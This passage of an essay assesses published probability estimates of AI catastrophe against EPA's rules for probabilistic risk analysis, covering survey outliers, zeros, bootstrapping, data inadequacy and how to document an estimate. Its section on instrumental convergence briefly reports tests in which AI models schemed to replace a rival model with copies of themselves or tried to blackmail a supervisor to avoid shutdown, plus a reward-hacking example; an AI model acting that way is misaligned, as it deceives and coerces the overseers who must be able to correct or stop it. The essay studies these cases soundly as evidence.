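Each person therefore affects more than an eighth of the runs. Bates repeated the analysis with only the 14 self-described experts, each of whom affects 36 percent of the runs, and again with the probabilities given by Carlsmith and ten of his reviewers, each of whom affects 44 percent.

In the comments, Bates counted the respondents who had given probabilities below 10 percent. Five people did so once, two people twice, two people three times, and one person four times. That makes 19 very low answers from 10 people. If those answers are spread evenly over the six steps, and we ignore missing answers, the chance that a run contains at least one is:

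1 − (1 − 19 ÷ 252)⁶ = 37.5%

Fewer than a quarter of the respondents gave any very low answers, but more than a third of the simulation runs contain at least one. Leaving out the one respondent who gave four such answers lowers that share of runs by six percentage points, to 31 percent. This change is about nine times the simulation's standard error.

### Zeros and the lower tail

Bates replaced answers of 0 and 100 percent with 1 and 99 percent, which affects the tails of the result. Some adjustment was necessary because a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Sanders thought this alone showed that the averaging method was wrong. Sevilla replied that anyone who gives a probability of exactly zero isn't taking the question seriously, and that an analyst can ignore such answers or move the most extreme ones inward.

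But "1 percent" is the analyst's number, and a respondent who wrote "0" might have meant one in a million. The essay doesn't give the number of zeros. The table shows roughly how the headline would change if one or five of the answers had been zeros:

| Value used in place of 0% | One such answer | Five such answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as Bates chose | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
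| 0.0001% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

How an analyst treats zeros can change a geometric mean by a factor of three. The simple mean, however, would fall by less than 0.03 percentage points in all of these cases, because 1 percent and one in a million are both close to zero.

At the upper end, the adjustment lowers the risk. Six answers of 100 percent are each changed to 99 percent, giving a product of 94 percent, while six answers of 99.9 percent are left unadjusted and give 99.4 percent. This matters much less than the change to the zeros, since it lowers the result by at most six percentage points.

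Analysts usually know least about the tails of their inputs, so EPA wants a written discussion of how good their information about the tails is. Bates discloses the adjustment and gives a reason for it, but doesn't test an alternative in the essay. After a commenter asked about outliers, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

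Bates wasn't sure it was reasonable to remove those answers, because a few people may have good grounds for thinking one step very unlikely. That concern is fair, but the headline estimate depends more on how the analyst treats a few extreme answers than on what most respondents said. The essay therefore fails this part of condition 6, which Bates could fix by reporting the trimmed result and how many answers were zero.

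### Resampling the respondents

A bootstrap, the resampling method that the tournament's organisers used, would show how much the results depend on who happened to answer, which no single deletion or adjustment does. Bates could resample the 42 respondents, run the whole simulation on the new group, and record the mean, median and share of runs below 3 percent. Repeating this a thousand times would give a range for each figure. A typical resample leaves out about 15 of the respondents and counts some of the others two or three times. The person with four very low answers would be missing from 36 percent of the resamples.

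Bates's count of very low answers allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty that comes from limited data. The respondents gave an average of 0.45 such answers each, with a standard error of 0.15. If the average were one standard error lower, 27 percent of the runs would contain a very low answer, and if it were one standard error higher, 47 percent would. The limited data therefore produces an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 0.7 from the simulation. Readers who see a smooth curve from 5,000 runs could easily overlook the larger uncertainty.

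The tournament's bootstrap resamples individual participants. But they debated in teams, and people who have read the same arguments may make similar forecasts, so it would be better to resample whole teams. If each team had ten superforecasters and teammates' forecasts had a correlation of 0.3, the 88 superforecasters would provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. The correct interval would be nearly twice as wide as one that treated all 88 as independent.

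A reader can find a rough interval by hand by sorting the forecasts of the 29 AI specialists who answered the extinction question. If the forecasts were independent, the range from the tenth lowest to the tenth highest would contain the median of the wider group about 94 percent of the time. Resampling can't correct for people who were never in the sample, so every resample of Bates's survey would consist of the same forum volunteers.

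## Requirements that cannot be met before the event

Bates could survey more people, but no survey can include a world that has already developed advanced AI and lived with the consequences. Several of EPA's requirements seem to assume such observations, so they may be impossible in principle to meet before the event.

EPA's exact wording matters here, because the agency often asks only for a discussion or adds a phrase such as "where possible".

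| Requirement | What EPA accepts | Result for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent the population under study | A discussion of "the degree" to which they do | Fails in principle for premise 5 |
| The distributions fit the observations | A discussion of goodness-of-fit statistics | Fails in principle |
| Variability is separate from uncertainty | Separation "where possible" | Can be met, but there is little to separate |
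| The tails are well understood | A "narrative and qualitative discussion" | Can be met by admitting ignorance |
| The analysis covers every source of uncertainty | Coverage "either quantitatively or qualitatively" | Can be met by listing what is missing |

Every author can meet the requirements on variability, tails and completeness with roughly the same sentence, so these requirements do little to separate careful estimates from careless ones.

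### A population with one member

In a water study, the population is the town's residents, and a surveyor can weigh some of them. The equivalent for Carlsmith's argument would be a population of worlds that develop advanced AI. We can observe only our own world, and we don't yet know how AI development will turn out here.

Condition 2 requires a discussion of how well the data represent the population, so an author could comply by writing that no such data exist. The appendix to EPA's guiding principles is harder to satisfy because it makes finding relevant and valid data a prerequisite for choosing a distribution. If the data come from somewhere else, the analyst should note each difference and say which way it probably biases the result. For example, measurements of arsenic in the air near smelters will almost certainly overstate average exposure in the United States, but an analyst can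 still use them for a high-end estimate.

Some of Carlsmith's premises have surrogate data of this sort. Companies' spending on AI is evidence about incentives (premise 2), and tests of current systems are evidence about how hard alignment is (premise 3). But the direction of the bias is less clear than with the smelters. Tests may overstate the danger because researchers design them to provoke bad behaviour, or understate it because later systems will be more capable and may hide their aims better.

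Premise 5, in which AI systems go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to permanent control, has no close surrogate data. EPA wants some case-specific data, whenever possible, to check surrogate data against, but collecting them here would require observing part of the disaster. Premise 5 therefore cannot, in principle, meet the representativeness requirement. For premises 1 to 4, an author could at least list the available data and discuss their biases.

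The estimates more clearly fail the goodness-of-fit requirement. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether observations could plausibly have come from the assumed distribution. Bates could compare curves with the 42 survey answers, but that would only test how well a curve describes opinions. Nobody can compare Carlsmith's 40 percent for premise 5 with a record of outcomes in similar cases.

EPA puts limited trust in these tests even when data exist, because with small samples they detect only large errors. The common Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the assumed cumulative curve and the observed one. With 42 observations, the gap has to exceed about 0.21 for the test to reject the curve at the usual 5 percent level. The test needs at least one observation, and with only one the gap has to exceed 0.975, so the test rejects the curve only if that observation falls in the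 outermost 2.5 percent at either end.

Waiting for the deadline might not help much either. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 5.1 and 0.38 percent for the same catastrophe, and you consider them equally credible. If the catastrophe doesn't happen by the deadline, your confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50 to 48.8 percent.

### Requirements that lose their content

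EPA's distinction between variability and uncertainty barely applies when there is only one outcome. If a hundred separate worlds developed advanced AI, each with an independent 5 percent risk of ruin, about five would be ruined. If there were instead a 5 percent chance that advanced AI is always fatal, either all of them would be ruined or none would. For a single world, the chance of ruin is 5 percent in both cases. An author can therefore meet this part of condition 5 by stating that the whole spread in the estimate is uncertainty.

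*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* comes close to such a statement, since Bates says the essay deals with uncertainty about the numerical values of inputs. But Bates measures that uncertainty by the differences between respondents, which in EPA's terms are variability in a population. A more detailed model could contain real variability, such as differences in caution between AI companies, and it would then be useful to separate that variability from uncertainty.

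In a water study, the discussion of tails is useful because a reader learns whether the 95th percentile depends on three households or three hundred. Every estimate of AI catastrophe would have to include much the same admission, that nobody has observed the tails. A reader would learn nothing from that admission, but could still learn something from how extreme judgments were handled.

EPA required only that an analysis disclose what it leaves out, not that it list every scenario. Much of the literature on AI catastrophe already does this in prose. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters, and they usually convey this through narrative or multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

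### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Grossi thinks disclosure can't make the estimate reliable. An author can add a catch-all category to the four-safeguard model for unforeseen ways to survive, but has no basis for giving it a probability, because people are bad at predicting what a new technology will do. For example, engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to patent the laser because it saw no use for one in telephones.

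Nor can an author know how the unlisted safeguards relate to the listed ones. Some might fail for the same reasons that alignment failed. Grossi concludes that we probably cannot give the total risk as either a number or a range, only as a figure that depends on the catch-all. If each listed safeguard has a 50 percent chance of working, and *c* is the chance that something unlisted saves us after all four fail, the figure is:

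6.25% × (1 − *c*)

The risk is 5.6 percent if *c* is 10 percent, and 0.6 percent if *c* is 90 percent.

In a reply to another critic, Leonard Dung, the trio of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede that their four safeguards may not be the only ones, so their method gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubt that this bound is much too high. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, the real reason will usually be on the list. That is true of parties because we have all been to many of them. The analogy requires similar experience of civilizations surviving powerful AI, which nobody has.

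Omissions have the opposite effect on Carlsmith's estimate, which is a lower bound because it covers only one route to catastrophe. In both cases, authors can usefully disclose the direction of the error without estimating its size.

Grossi also points out that assessing a risk can change it. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, he suggests, less money went into nuclear research, which left the world with older and less safe reactors. An attempt to ban AI research could similarly fail and leave people with outdated methods for controlling the systems that get built. Listing more scenarios would not fix this problem, but an author could handle it by stating which policies the estimate assumes.

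### The case that the data are inadequate

EPA places a firm proviso before all these requirements: probabilistic techniques are viable "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". On a strict reading, an AI estimate fails this proviso before a reviewer reaches the eight conditions.

To reject Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1 percent as too high at the usual 5 percent significance level, a statistician would need to see 58 worlds like ours pass the deadline safely, since 0.949⁵⁸ is just under 0.05. Rejecting the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by the same test would take 787 worlds.

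Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the best-known case for ignoring such estimates in government. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic:

- Induction uses the record of similar events. Car insurers have a good record, and their estimates might vary by 20 percent depending on the dataset. Proposed comparisons for AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
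- Deduction uses a reliable model of how the world works. No such model exists for technological progress and governance.
- Subjective judgment is what remains, and it varies enormously. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph.

They also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons they could accept when it restricts their freedom, and that forecasters' beliefs aren't such reasons. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would burden companies and researchers who may reasonably reject the forecast.

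Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although nobody has observed such an event. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. So the strict reading goes too far if it rejects a probability only because no such catastrophe has happened. Small AI accidents can be counted too, but nobody knows how their frequency relates to the frequency of large ones.

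A tested theory of that relationship would supply some of the missing support without waiting for a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their objection is empirical and that the situation could in principle change, though they don't expect it to. The theory needed for deduction does not exist yet but might be developed in time, whereas the data needed for induction about whole AI transitions cannot exist in time.

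Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing about the direction of the errors. They give several reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk, such as that people who already worry about AI tend to join the field. They don't consider underestimates because, in their view, those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that uncertainty applies in both directions, which seems right because the claim about restrictions is also a forecast without a reference class.

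Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline, a problem that better data might not solve. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them, but AI companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. A regulator needs to know how much a rule would lower the risk, and can't work that out from a total that already includes an unknown amount of safety work.

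### Whether the assumptions are credible

EPA's proviso also requires credible assumptions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes one that supports Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4. This assumption, instrumental convergence, is that power helps with so many goals that many kinds of AI system would pursue it.

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third, which is the strongest, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only weaker claims. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

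One argument for the strong claim is that training often produces the wrong goals. For example, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment that a catastrophe would require. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research.

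A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about its willingness to disempower humanity, because the answer may not predict its behaviour. Cappelen and colleagues cite tests in which AI models schemed to replace a competing model with copies of themselves, or tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down. Those tests don't show a willingness to disempower humanity either.

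Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most possible goals favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. In response, Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which an agent can never leave once it enters. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter the network. So either designers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

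Thorstad shows that the arguments for a premise are incomplete, not that the premise is false. A reader who found him persuasive might halve the probabilities of premises 3 and 4, to 20 and 32.5 percent, which would lower Carlsmith's estimate to 1.3 percent. Researchers can also continue this dispute with better theory and experiments before any catastrophe. Doubts about the credibility of the assumptions therefore do not make the requirement impossible to meet in principle.

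### The case for accepting judgment

EPA's principles count against reading "adequate supporting data" as ruling out judgment. They accept probabilities that express a degree of belief, and they permit expert judgment if the analyst identifies it as such. The appendix lists "self assessment", which is what Carlsmith did, among the informal methods of eliciting judgments.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar argument from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. The paper treats the difference from AI as one of degree, since risk management often depends on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative assessments. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options and also needs justification. The difference between the two cases is large, however,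 because the *Challenger* engineers had at least seen damaged seals from earlier flights.

Carlsmith defends his numbers on similar grounds. He sympathizes with extreme scepticism about forecasts decades ahead, but thinks "we can do better than brute agnosticism". He argues that if we care about the future and can influence it, we will often bet on it through our actions, even when we make no explicit forecast.

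Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If a regulator values 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the rule is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above about 1 in 800,000. A regulator who accepts those figures and rejects the rule as too expensive is implicitly assuming that the probability is lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor would see a danger here, because when the loss is so large, even a poorly supported probability can justify drastic measures. The example also assumes that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth, which is another judgment. But deciding on the rule without stating a probability is still a bet, and one that is harder to criticize.

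Stating numbers also reveals disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose probability was about a thousand times lower. Without the number, nobody would have known how differently she was using the word, though Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case as evidence that numbers communicate badly. Carlsmith mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that makes debate productive, and by that standard his percentages have worked well.

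The lenient reading therefore fits EPA's text better. But an exposure study might use judgment for one or two inputs among many measured ones, whereas all six of Carlsmith's inputs are judgments. EPA was also reluctant to apply the policy even to human dose-response. Its principles would allow such an estimate into review, but they give no reason to rely on it as if it were based on measurements.

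### Whether a track record can stand in for data

A forecaster with a good record might deserve trust even on a question that has no data. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score participants on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

They had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

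| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the specialists' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by a factor of about 65. They aren't, because one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, probably explains most of them. The right factor is well below 65, and it applies only to beliefs about how fast AI would improve, so it can't settle how dangerous very capable systems would be.

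Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. For example, specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists answering within their own fields were about equally accurate.

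Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would also have an excellent record on human extinction until extinction occurred.

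The institute found no correlation between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so a regulator can't use the record so far to choose between estimates. Skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions measure it only roughly, which would make any real correlation look weaker.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists gave it 9 percent. Questions on which the two groups differ this much are the most useful, because the outcome will favour one group's forecast over the other's.

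Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any forecasting record could help with very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1 percent. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under another common rule.

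These numbers are large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Large exaggerations take even fewer questions to detect. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because the chance of seeing no events if they were right is only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰).

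Forecasters could therefore, in principle, build a track record on rare events. But no number of questions about earthquakes, coups or bank failures can settle whether skill at predicting those events carries over to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the missing reference class is much stronger than their point about scoring.

### Reporting ignorance separately

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting more than a probability. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single figure mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in AI risk.

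He illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The chance of rolling a star then has three reasonable answers:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star among six sides, so Belief is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
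- Probability, if the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, is 1/3.

An expert on AI could divide 100 percent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn applies this to the follow-up project's concerned group, whose median estimate was 25 percent before the discussions. That figure could mean 25 percent certainty of catastrophe, 75 percent certainty of safety and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.1 percent certainty of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certainty of safety and 99.6 percent ignorance, because the evidence for catastrophe is still a quarter of all the evidence. Plausibility, which is certainty of catastrophe plus ignorance, is 25 percent in the first case and 99.7 percent in the second. A policymaker would want to know which the expert meant.

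Converting these figures back into a probability requires another assumption. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and uses the ratio of the evidence, which gives 25 percent in both cases. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety would give 49.9 percent in the second case. An even split would give 5/12 for the die instead of 1/3.

Analysts must make more choices when they combine experts' answers. For two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe, Lohn gets a combined Belief of 32 percent if both assign the rest to ignorance. If they assign the rest to certainty of safety, he gets 3 or 4.2 percent, depending on the combination rule. He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". These measures may be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had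 less practice with them.

A report in this form could satisfy several of EPA's conditions. The principles allow scientifically defensible innovations, and stating ignorance separately would make the disclosures under condition 5 and the tenth principle more informative. Condition 7 would not be an obstacle, since Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and also ask about the evidence for and against an outcome. Under condition 3, the author would have to show how much the result depends on the combination rule. But the new figures are also judgments, so they wouldn't provide representative data or anything to test for fit.

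Using Belief and Plausibility instead of a probability would in effect replace EPA's standard. In Lohn's high-ignorance case, multiplying them by 8 billion lives gives between 8 million and nearly 8 billion expected deaths. A regulator could not compare that range with the cost of a rule without a further principle for choosing a value within it, such as guarding against the worst plausible case.

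Grossi's proposal also meets EPA's conditions only in part. Stating the risk for several values of the catch-all would be a good sensitivity analysis and would disclose what the model leaves out, as EPA asks. But under his stronger conclusion, that no number or range for the total is defensible, an estimate could not include the output distribution that condition 5 requires. A regulator who accepted that conclusion would have to choose policies that make sense at almost any level of risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend.

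## How to prepare an estimate that passes as far as possible

An analyst who still wants to give a regulator a number should start with the decision it will inform, because a cheap rule may need only a few lines of arithmetic while an expensive one may justify months of work.

### Choosing how much analysis to do

EPA thinks a Monte Carlo analysis may be useful when a cautious screening estimate exceeds the level of concern, or when action would be expensive and the exposure is marginal. It may be unnecessary when the remedy costs little. For an AI estimate, the tiered approach comes down to a choice like this:

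| Level of analysis | Enough when |
|---|---|
| Screening calculation | Every serious estimate leads to the same decision |
| Bounded range | The whole range lies on one side of the regulator's threshold |
| Full simulation | The range crosses the threshold, and there is evidence for at least some of the input distributions |

In the earlier example, a rule costs $10 billion and a regulator values 8 billion lives at $10 million each. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, the rule is worth its cost if it removes one part in 30,000 of the extinction risk, and at the AI specialists' 3 percent, one part in 240,000. The hard question is whether the rule would reduce the risk at all, which a regulator can't determine by simulating the risk itself.

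A bounded range is the better choice when the regulator has a threshold. Carlsmith's low and high inputs give a range of 1 to 40 percent. If the regulator would act on any risk above 0.5 percent, someone who accepts that range has no reason to simulate the distribution within it. If the threshold is 10 percent, it falls inside the range and more work might help. But simulating six opinions adds no evidence about whether the risk is above 10 percent, so the analyst would probably do better to report the range and study the input that contributes most to it.

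A low screening estimate can justify ending the analysis only if it overstates the risk. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound, so a regulator could use it to justify further analysis but not to justify stopping.

### What goes in the file

A full submission has nine parts.

1. The question and its resolution rule. Name the outcome, the deadline, the records that will settle the matter and the body that will read them. Add a few invented borderline cases with a verdict on each, such as a world where AI systems run the power grid but a government could still switch them off. If two colleagues classify the cases differently, rewrite the rule.

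2. A diagram and an equation. A Bayesian network is a suitable diagram, with a box for each quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, apply such networks to AI-enabled hacking. In a diagram of Carlsmith's argument, a box for the speed of AI progress would have arrows to premises 3, 4 and 5. The equation would be the product of the six premises, plus a term for catastrophes that bypass one of them.

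3. The inputs. Give every number its own row, with its source, its date and the type of evidence: measured, borrowed from another setting, elicited or assumed. Include the numbers that the analyst chose alone, such as the value that replaces an answer of 0 percent.

4. The elicitation protocol and the coded answers. Provide the exact questions, the number of people approached, the number who agreed, and each person's answers under a letter code. Ask for the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess, so that the file shows how unsure each person was. Also ask everyone for the final probability directly, and compare it with the product of their own answers.

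5. The code, with its random seeds. A product of six numbers fits in one spreadsheet cell. A simulation needs the program, the input file, the software version, the seeds and the output that a correct rerun should give. For slow models, EPA recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into slices and draws from all of them, so that fewer runs are enough to cover the tails.

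6. The sensitivity ranking. Rank the inputs by their contribution to the spread, then try at least one other model structure. EPA also wants readers to understand which assumptions are unimportant and why, and Carlsmith's premise 6 would be one of these.

7. At least two dependence assumptions. Run the model once with independent inputs and once with inputs that rise and fall together. Say which version supplies the headline figure and why. If the two versions would lead to different decisions, put both in the headline.

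8. Point estimates beside the distributions. Show the product of the central values, the mean, the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles in one table. If the product is far from the simulated mean, explain the gap.

9. What the estimate leaves out. List the missing routes to catastrophe, the missing ways of avoiding it, and the policies that the estimate takes for granted. Say whether each omission makes the figure too high or too low, or admit that the direction is unknown.

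A screening calculation can omit the code and the distributions, but it still needs a question, an equation, sourced inputs and a list of omissions.

### One row of the input table

Here is the row for Carlsmith's premise 3, turned on its side to fit the page:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Building APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | Published |
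| Assumed true | Premises 1 and 2 | Published |
| Value | 40% | Published |
| Date | April 2021 | Published |
| Source | Carlsmith | Published |
| Type of evidence | His own judgment | Published |
| Main reasons for doubt | Ordinary testing should expose many faulty systems, and researchers have 50 years to make progress | Published |
| Other people's values | Reviewers' figures, and 72.8% in Bates's survey for a similar question | Published |
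| Variability or uncertainty | Uncertainty | A reviewer can infer it |
| Estimate if the premise is certain | 12.8% | A reviewer can calculate it |
| Links to other inputs | About 15% without strong incentives; nothing on premises 4 and 5 | Partly blank |
| Low and high values | | Blank |
| Shape of the distribution | | Blank |
| Share of the variance | | Blank |
| Value after the May 2022 revision | | Blank |
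| Test for "much harder" | | Blank |

Ten of the sixteen fields can be filled from published material, even though the report was not written as a regulatory submission. Carlsmith could supply the low and high values, the distribution's shape and the revised figure from memory or old notes. The share of the variance could be calculated once all six premises had ranges.

The last field needs more thought because "much harder" could mean that the safe version costs at least twice as much, or that it takes a year longer to build. Someone who gives 40 percent on the first reading might give 60 percent on the second. Under type of evidence, the entry in all six rows would be "judgment", and a regulator should see that before seeing the result.

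### Recognizing false precision

A reviewer can test for false precision by varying the inputs slightly. Carlsmith gives his probabilities in steps of five points, so rounding alone could put each one off by up to 2.5 points. If all six are lowered by that amount, their product is 3.9 percent, and if all six are raised by it, the product is 6.6 percent. The product of the stated probabilities, 5.1 percent, is useful for checking the arithmetic, but the inputs justify no more precision than "about 5 percent."

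With the code, a reviewer can run two other tests by rerunning the simulation with new random seeds and then without one expert's inputs. The headline estimate shouldn't include any digit that changes in either test. A reported range is also suspicious if it is much narrower than the disagreement among the people who supplied the inputs.

Some analysts avoid the problem by not giving exact probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take a method engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft and replace precise probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They designed it to cover many hazards at modest depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors combine test results from the AI system with their own judgment, record their assumptions, and enter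 everything in a workbook available on the project's website.

Bands suit inputs as uncertain as these, but they can separate similar estimates and group very different ones. If one band runs from 1 to 10 percent and the next from 10 to 100, estimates of 9 and 11 percent fall in different bands while 11 and 90 percent share one. Bands also widen quickly when an analyst multiplies them. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If each probability has a tenfold range, the product has a thousandfold range. A band is also not a distribution, so an analyst who wants to simulate has to decide how likely each value inside it is and justify that choice under condition 5.

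### Narrower models

Models of AI-enabled cybercrime can supply much more of the documentation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack and publishes the full baseline for one of them.

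In that scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The expected damage without AI is the number of groups, times attempts per group per year, times the chance of success, times the cost of each success:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

| Input | What rests on data | What rests on judgment |
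|---|---|---|
| 10 groups | A count of one gang's affiliates; the share of attacks that start with a software flaw | The size of other gangs; the share with enough skill |
| 200 attempts | Counts of past victims | Days of work per attack; the choice among three conflicting estimates |
| 6.4% success | A few surveys, for example of failed backups | The probabilities of all nine uncertain steps |
| $0.8 million | Surveys of recovery costs and ransoms | How to convert typical ransoms into a mean |
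| Effect of AI | Scores on two hacking benchmarks | What those scores mean for real attacks |

So even here measurement covers only part of each input. But Murray and colleagues give sources, ranges and reasons for the baseline figures, and an outsider can use these to find mistakes.

The estimate of 200 attempts comes from weighing 150, based on how long attacks take, against 350, based on past successes, and 400, based on the steady income a group needs. The two higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attempts succeed, but the step probabilities multiply to 6.4 percent. At that rate, the two figures rise to roughly 550 and 625, both above the file's 95th percentile of 500.

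This matters because the estimate based on past successes implies 35 successful attacks per group each year, while 200 attempts at a 6.4 percent success rate give only 13. With 35, the annual damage would be $280 million. Murray and colleagues scale up their ransom figure to cover about 3,000 criminals worldwide, which gives roughly $600 million a year. With 35 successes per group, the total would be $1.7 billion. The company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million, so the lower figure fits better. Nobody could check premise 5 against outside data in this way.

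The estimate of AI's effect is much less secure. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, for the ransomware scenario only. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used simulated experts, copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five specialists.

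On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between simulated panels' estimates and known benchmark results. That is encouraging, but estimates that were all a tenth of the true values would still correlate perfectly with them.

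The simulated experts also produced a strange result. In two of the nine scenarios, attackers using the AI of late 2025 did less expected damage than attackers without it. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way, and also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

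With illustrative low, middle and high values of 1, 10 and 40 groups, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the middle value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10. Expected damage drops by about a quarter, although nobody has predicted fewer groups.

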